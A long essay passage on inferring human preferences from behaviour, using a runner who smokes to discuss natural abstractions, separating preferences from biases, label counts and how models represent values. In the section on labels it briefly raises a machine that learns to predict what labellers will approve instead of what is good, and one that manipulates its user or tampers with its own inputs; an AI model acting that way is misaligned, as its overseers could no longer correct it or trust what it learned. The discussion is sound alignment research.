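*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such modules are useful, using simulated pedestrians. Each pedestrian had preferences among 24 destinations and held beliefs, some false, about which ones were open. One network had to predict destinations through separate desire and belief modules. On patterns of false belief absent from its training, it predicted the right destination 51.9% of the time after seeing the whole path, compared with 41.3% for a network with the same inputs but no such modules.

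This supports the commenter, but the simulator generated all the behaviour from beliefs and desires, and the pedestrians were roughly rational. The researchers also trained the modules on the true beliefs and desires, and they don't claim that a network could identify these without labels. Removing the desire module made predictions much worse, but removing the belief module changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a learner trained only to predict destinations would have gained little from keeping beliefs separate.

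There is some evidence that language models represent a character's beliefs separately from the facts. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, could decode what a character in a story believed separately from what was true in the story. However, the representation of the character's belief shifted with changes in wording that should not have mattered. Separating a preference from a bias is also harder than separating a belief from a fact, because a story usually states the facts.

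### What a person's choices have in common

The theorem on natural latents suggests which concepts a learner would draw from the runner's choices. Let X₁ record whether she smokes on each evening of one year, and X₂ the same for the next year. Suppose how often she smokes depends only on t = w + b, where w is how much she wants to smoke and b is the pull of a habit she would rather not have. If w and b are stable, t is approximately a natural latent, because either year's record is enough to estimate t closely, and the two records are independent given t.

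But w is not a natural latent. With w = 2 and b = 0 she is a contented smoker, and with w = −1 and b = 3 she wants to stop and can't. Both give t = 2 and the same pattern of smoking, so a learner can't tell them apart however many evenings it observes. By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, anything a learner can recover from each year separately is a function of t, the mixture of preference and bias.

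This agrees with Armstrong's prediction that simple variables drawn from a policy will mix the two. Looking at more kinds of choice helps only a little. A concern for health affects running, diet and visits to the doctor, so it might well be a natural latent across them. But impulsiveness also affects many kinds of choice, including whether people skip runs or smoke.

To separate w from b, a learner needs evidence that the two affect differently. A person's response to new information might provide it. If the runner reads that smoking is more dangerous than she thought, a preference that depends on her beliefs about health should change, while a habit may not. But if she keeps smoking, she may be addicted, may not believe what she read, or may like smoking enough to accept the risk. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour alone does not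 determine a person's rewards, beliefs and patience, and that economists and machine learning researchers get around this with different assumptions.

Watching an agent learn has similar limits as a way to infer its preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent whose average shortfall from the best policy approaches zero over time. An observer who knows only this can generally infer just the agent's favourite action in each state from its behaviour. To infer how the agent ranks the other actions, the observer needs a further assumption, such as that the agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones.

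The gap between what people do and what they approve of is more promising. In a comment on Armstrong's article, Sammy Martin proposed treating approval as a second source of information. People's preferences should affect their actions and their approval equally, whereas many biases do not. If the runner's approval of smoking is a = w + b′, where b′ is whatever distorts her judgement, then w cancels and t − a = b − b′.

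Suppose t = 2 and a = −1. If her approval is undistorted, then w = −1 and b = 3, so she wants to stop. If instead her behaviour is undistorted and she condemns smoking only to seem respectable, then w = 2 and b′ = −3. The comparison shows a total distortion of 3, but we can't tell where it lies without an assumption. Martin accepted that people would still have to label what counts as a bias, though perhaps with far fewer labels.

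### The price in labels

Armstrong counts labels such as "this is a bias" as normative assumptions. Anyone who uses labels to answer the theorem therefore accepts its conclusion and argues that the missing assumptions are easy to supply.

Two labels are enough to rule out the wrong decompositions of the runner's two daily choices. The label "her smoking is a mistake" rules out the indifferent, greedy and sign-flipped decompositions, because smoking doesn't make her worse off under any of them. The label "her running is not a mistake" rules out the anti-greedy one, leaving only the intended decomposition of the original five.

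The machine still has to generalise to her other choices, which a good ontology makes easier. If the machine has the concept of giving in to a craving, it can extend the label about smoking to late-night snacks. Without that concept, it may need a separate label for each new kind of choice. A shared ontology can therefore reduce the number of labels needed, but it does not determine which decomposition is correct.

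In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, labels do much more than this, because a few of them are enough for a machine to start learning from psychology papers and novels. Without them, a psychology paper is just more human behaviour to predict. Armstrong's *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that telling a machine to take a collection of psychology research as roughly true might be enough. When a reader asked whether this would produce the right assumptions, Armstrong said no, but he expected it to come closer than other approaches.

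Armstrong also worried that the scenario is circular. He considered a saying attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war as war is worse than peace. Before adding this to a list of human preferences, a sensible reader would ask whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had experienced and what has changed since. Answering those questions takes some understanding of what people want and how they err, which is what the machine was supposed to get from the text. The machine could try to copy people's ability to interpret one another, but it might need the same understanding to find that ability in the brain.

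This worry is weaker for machines that learn from text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, leading language models match human performance on many tests of theory of mind, so predicting text apparently teaches them much about how people interpret one another. But a model can predict what people would call a preference without using their judgment as its own standard. Lewis's distinction applies here too. Labels that appear only in the training text are more theory, and they constrain a machine's aims only if developers build it to treat them as correct.

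### Good, and marked as good

Treating labels as correct can also favour the wrong concept. Let G be the concept "good" and M the concept "what the labellers will mark as good". M fits every label by definition, but G doesn't fit the mistaken ones, so labels can never favour G over M, and every mistake favours M. Only simplicity can favour G, and a world model with a short description of human values may have an equally short description of human approval.

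In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth hoped that noisy data would stop a learner from modelling how people produced the labels. A rough calculation suggests that noise may do this only while there are fairly few labels. Suppose labellers are wrong 5% of the time, in a pattern that takes 1,000 extra bits to describe. A learner that uses G and treats the mistakes as random needs about 0.29 bits per label to record where they occur. After about 3,500 labels, M gives the shorter description of the data. The learning-theory bound for an error of at most 0.1% was much higher, at about 18,500 labels even for a 20-bit concept.

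If the mistakes were random, M would lose this advantage, because the learner could not predict them either way. Wentworth did not expect developers to be so lucky by default, because he thought most training objectives are such poor proxies that even a little data would distinguish them from human values.

A developer could try to exclude M by building in a model of where labels come from, for instance that labellers know what is good and sometimes make random mistakes. Kosoy said a learner still needs this kind of model. But it is a planner for the labellers, because it describes how their values produce their labels, and other, wrong planners fit the labels equally well.

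As an extreme example, Kosoy described the hypothesis that the user has completely alien values and is only pretending to be human, as if on a film set. This hypothesis can predict every label correctly. She added that a machine might also manipulate the user or tamper with its own inputs, and then correctly predicting everything observable would no longer be enough to infer the right values.

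## Whether human values are a natural abstraction

A few labels can single out human values only if those values have a short description in the learner's ontology. Whether they do depends on what "human values" means. The phrase has at least four senses, which the runner who smokes can illustrate:

- the things she cares about, such as her lungs, her friends and the trees along her route;
- the preferences that drive her choices, meaning how much each of those things matters to her once we set her mistakes aside;
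- whatever people in general mean when they say "human values";
- what she would endorse if she had all the facts and a very long time to think.

Wentworth's argument works best for the things the runner cares about. The concepts "lung", "friend" and "tree" help predict much more than her behavior, so a capable learner has reason to acquire them. Wentworth later explained that his 70% estimate from 2020 covered the natural abstraction hypothesis together with the claim that these inputs to human values are natural abstractions. He raised it to at least 85% in late 2021. He said he was agnostic about whether values themselves are a natural abstraction, and admitted that *Alignment By Default* had communicated the distinction poorly. He thought niceness and cooperation were better candidates, though perhaps only in a world populated mainly by human minds.

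The claim about inputs is still useful. The runner wants living trees to exist, not just the experience of seeing them, yet "tree" is a concept in her mind. If that concept is natural, a machine can have it too and can look after the trees she means.

### What a natural vocabulary leaves open

Suppose the runner's reward function is a weighted sum, R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, in which each f is a concept from the world model and each w is how much that concept matters to her. In a model with a million concepts, naming one takes 20 bits. A weight with a hundred possible values takes about 7 more. A reward function with 50 concepts then takes 50 × 27 = 1,350 bits, and by the earlier bound about 9,400 labels are enough to learn it with at most 10% error. Real preferences are surely messier than a weighted sum, but using concepts already in the model still takes far less information than defining lungs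 and friends from scratch.

The reduction in description length depends only on the concepts being natural. As with the sign flip, the same vocabulary can express the opposite weights just as briefly. After Wentworth's clarification, the reply to Armstrong and Mindermann therefore has a natural vocabulary for reward functions, but no argument that the weights or the distinction between preference and bias are natural.

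### Everyday values and considered values

Steven Byrnes, the reviewer who proposed the concept "head or thumb", doubted that values are a natural abstraction in either the everyday or the long-reflection sense. He wrote that if someone showed him ten examples of what an ideal philosopher would value after long reflection, he wouldn't recognise the concept. This is a problem for any method that relies on people to label examples of that concept.

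Any model trained on human language can easily learn the everyday sense of "human values", whether or not the concept is natural, because the phrase will be in its training data. But Byrnes thought that people use the phrase in contradictory ways. He expected that a machine maximising "human values" in the average YouTube video's sense would produce a lot of performative virtue and do little to improve the world. Wentworth agreed, and gave the same reasons for being much less confident that human values are natural abstractions than that their inputs are.

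A commenter defended the everyday sense by comparing a sphere with the shape of a human body. Many alien civilisations would have the concept of a sphere. Few would think of the human shape on their own, but any that dealt with humans would soon have a mental shorthand for it. The commenter thought values are like the human shape, and that this would be enough for a developer who planned to find the concept inside a trained model and make it the model's goal. This is a good answer to the worry that a machine would lack the concept, but it doesn't make the concept any more coherent.

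In the discussion of Wentworth's post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), one participant argued that even the values people would endorse on reflection might help a machine predict them. Someone watching a young cousin grow up can often guess what the cousin will come to value, just as it is easier to predict students' errors on a maths problem if you know the correct answer. Another participant doubted that values have a correct answer, arguing that neither what people say they want nor what they would endorse on reflection is coherent enough to extend far beyond present circumstances. The maths analogy assumes that reflection leads to roughly the same values however it proceeds. If someone could end up endorsing either abstinence or carefree smoking, depending on which books she read first, a machine would have several answers to choose from.

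### Too many natural concepts

Charlie Steiner raised a different problem in *One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them* (2022). People describe one another in many vocabularies, several of which contain a concept called "human values". Steiner argued that if one of these concepts is natural, nearly all of them probably are, and they may form a continuum. Developers would then have to choose their examples much more carefully.

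By the earlier bound, if two concepts disagree about one case in a thousand, it takes about 4,600 random labels to tell them apart with 99% confidence. A developer could use far fewer by labelling the disputed cases, but would first have to know which cases those are.

*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that naturalness comes in degrees. A concept is more natural if efficient learners favour it more strongly and its embedding is simpler, so machines will mostly use the most natural version. The author guessed that the most natural version of human values would be a minimal model of what the different versions have in common, rather than "ideal values", the ones that fully informed people would be happy for a powerful system to pursue. A commenter objected that this concedes Steiner's point. The reply was that the minimal model would be safe to optimise, but nobody in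 the exchange gave an argument for that. If one account of the runner's values favours letting her smoke and another favours stopping her, what they have in common may not cover smoking.

Another reader suggested that natural concepts need only let an AI do a narrow technical task without strange side effects. Wentworth also expects the first uses of strong AI to be in science and engineering. Using AI for such tasks may be sensible, but it avoids the problem of inferring human preferences.

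### Concepts that depend on the judge

In a 2024 post, Wentworth guessed that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about advanced AI, expects machines to think in concepts alien to humans, at least where it matters. Wentworth gave this view a 10–20% chance of being right. Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't be surprised to find electrons in a machine's ontology, but that he expected much larger differences in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the internals of whoever is applying them. For example, people treat "easy to understand" as a feature of a proof, but it depends on the reader's mind, and a machine that has nothing like effort might have no such concept. Yudkowsky regards human values as heavily reflective.

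One commenter answered that an observer could learn what an alien species values, or finds easy to understand, without using its own capacity for self-reflection, because these would be facts about the aliens. Wentworth replied to Yudkowsky about a year and a half later, agreeing that a machine wouldn't use "easy to understand" internally as humans do. But he thought that "easy for a human to understand" might still be a natural concept for predicting humans, though he wasn't confident of this.

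The answer works less well for "mistake" than for "easy to understand", which one can test by timing readers and counting their errors. What counts as a mistake depends on what humans would call one, and they don't all agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Joan Miller, who found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices violate a standard axiom of rational choice. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also change how people judge their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a decomposition contains information about the culture, personality and history of whoever makes it.

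### Where taste ends and bias begins

People agree in many cases about what is a bias and what is a preference. Armstrong's *Three anchorings* gives three reasons someone might offer more for one box of chocolates than for another. The buyer may have just thought about a higher number, the seller of the other box may have been rude, or the chocolates may taste better. Almost everyone calls the effect of the number a bias and the effect of taste a preference. Armstrong expected people to disagree about the rude seller.

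The series also shows how similar a bias and a preference can be, since in each case one detail changes the price. In his pessimistic scenario, Armstrong suggests that anchoring is more like a taste than like hindsight bias or racial bias. If so, biases would not form a cluster that a learner could pick up from a few examples. Preferences and biases may also share machinery in the brain, just as the moral concern with purity reuses part of the emotion of disgust. People's theory of mind could be just as entangled with everything else.

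Armstrong gave a numerical example in which a person bids for chocolate in a second-price auction. The winner pays the second-highest bid, so the person has no reason to bid more or less than the chocolate is worth to them. The auctioneer calls milk chocolate "sweet" and dark chocolate "sour", and first mentions a random number, either 60 or 0. The person bids as follows.

| Number mentioned | Bid for "sweet" milk | Bid for "sour" dark |
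|---|---|---|
| 60 | €50 | €40 |
| 0 | €30 | €20 |

The obvious explanation is that this person values milk at €40 and dark at €30, and that anchoring moves each bid by €10. But the person might instead get €10 worth of satisfaction from naming a price close to a number they have just heard, which would make the number's effect a preference. The difference between milk and dark has three possible explanations. The person may prefer milk. They may value dark at €40 and milk at €30 but be swayed by the words, so that "sweet" adds €10 to a bid and "sour" subtracts €10. Or they may prefer dark but actually enjoy chocolate €10 more or less depending on what it is called. Combining these with the two explanations of the number's effect gives six decompositions, and specifying one takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

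The choice affects what a machine should do when it buys chocolate for this person. It should buy milk if they prefer milk, and dark if the words merely mislead them. If they enjoy the words, it should buy dark and call it "sweet", which would be worth €50 to them.

More experiments don't necessarily show whether a bidder is biased by a number or enjoys matching it. If the bidder could choose the number, someone who enjoys matching it might choose 0 and get the same satisfaction at a lower price. Someone who knows that anchoring biases them might choose their real valuation. But one could also explain that second choice by adding a taste for naming one's real valuation when asked. This explanation looks contrived to us because we assume that people want money and don't care about random numbers, but those are normative assumptions too.

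A good ontology would help to predict the bids. People's estimates of prices, dates and distances all shift toward numbers they have just heard, so this tendency could well be a natural concept. But the concept predicts the same bids whether we call the effect a bias or a taste. In *Anchoring vs Taste* (2019), Armstrong separates the two by looking at how an agent works internally. One module models the situation and passes information to another, which assesses the price. If that information includes whether a bar contains nuts, but not a number from a film, then the influence of the nuts on the price is a preference and the influence of the number is a bias. This still requires assuming that only what the first module passes on counts as a preference.

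### Do trained models converge?

Researchers have begun to test whether different neural networks learn the same concepts. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which is that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. To test it, researchers give two networks matching inputs and measure how closely the networks match in which inputs they represent as similar.

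*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that network size alone can inflate these similarity measurements. Wide networks look similar by chance when there are few inputs. Deep networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best match. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the input pairings to measure how much similarity arises by chance. After they corrected for it, the trend towards a shared overall geometry largely disappeared. Networks still agreed on which inputs are nearest neighbours, though not on the distances between them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replied that the correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove the trend, so convergence in overall geometry remains an open question.

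The networks' agreement about which things are neighbours is encouraging for the inputs to values, because a learner that places oaks near birches and far from buses has much of what it needs for the concept "tree". But the networks may agree partly because people build them alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random, untrained weights had a similarity score of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Gröger and colleagues found that network width inflates this score, so the exact gap may mean little, but models can score high without learning anything about the world.

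### Values inside language models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for moral concepts in 14 language models from four families. They used a theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they averaged a model's internal activity over about 200 short scenarios, then subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios to get a direction in the model's activity. They then checked whether these directions could pick out Reddit posts that people had labelled with the same concerns.

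All five directions did better than chance in all seven models that had only learned to predict text, though the weakest did only slightly better. Strengthening or weakening a direction also shifted the model's answers to a moral questionnaire steadily in the way expected in 68 of 70 cases. Further training made care more distinct in one Llama model and all five concerns less distinct in one Qwen model.

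These results support the idea that a few hundred labels can locate a value-laden concept in a trained model. They don't show that the five concerns are the natural way to divide up morality, because the researchers chose the categories and supplied the examples. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) offers some evidence about structure. It describes directions for ten values, such as benevolence and achievement, whose arrangement inside a model roughly matched the circle that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory predicts. However, *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found little sign of a shared structure across languages in how moral values predict models' decisions about dilemmas.

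Identifying which concern a post is about also doesn't establish how much its writer cares about it. A model may represent care and loyalty clearly, and predict that most people would condemn a betrayal, without representing how a particular person would trade care off against loyalty. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so even a perfect list of someone's values wouldn't show how that person constructs preferences from them.

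In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested more directly how well language models predict people's choices. In one task, models predicted which of two gambles people would take in 9,831 problems from a large dataset of human choices. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with choosing the higher expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions came closer to what people had done.

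In a second task, models inferred what someone liked from what they had chosen. Across 47 cases, GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's. Psychologists have found that people also assume others are more rational than they really are, so the model interpreted choices much as people do, and made the same mistake.

This is to be expected of a model that learned theory of mind from human writing. It is useful in practice, because a machine that shares people's ordinary interpretations will usually interpret their labels as intended. But it doesn't show that any good predictor of human behaviour would arrive at the same interpretations. A learner trained only to predict the gambles would have dropped the assumption of rationality. The second task also doesn't test whether a model can separate preferences from biases. GPT-4o could do well on it by treating the chooser as rational,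 since its inferences had a correlation of 0.95 with those of a rational model as well.

*Abstractions are not Natural* points out that concepts also depend on a learner's senses. A system that can't see colour won't form the concept "blue". Language models learn from records made by human observers, so they are poor evidence about which concepts a very different learner would form.

### When familiar cases run out

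A concept that fits every familiar case can still break down in new ones. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong calls this "model splintering" and uses "concept extrapolation" for the task of extending the concept sensibly. In one of his examples, a machine learns to classify pictures of smiling people that have "happy" written on them and pictures of unsmiling people marked "sad". The machine can fit the data using either the face or the word. The difference between classifying by face and classifying by word shows only when the machine can change the words.

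Some concepts have several successors rather than one obvious one. "Temperature" once covered both how hot something is and how hot it feels, and physics and neuroscience now each have a descendant of it. Armstrong doubts that human values have a true essence that would settle such cases. He still thinks extrapolation can succeed, citing the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He also believes, though he hasn't proved it, that actual human happiness would be a fairly simple explanation of the data for a machine trained on videos of happy people. The hypothesis that only the videos matter would fit the data better, but he expects that developers could rule it out fairly easily.

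Smoking damages the runner's lungs and also breaks a promise she made to herself. The label "her smoking is a mistake" doesn't specify which of these makes it a mistake. A machine that had learned to protect her health would fit every label, and so would one that had learned to help her keep her promises. But if a new drug then made smoking harmless, the first machine would let her smoke and the second would still try to stop her.
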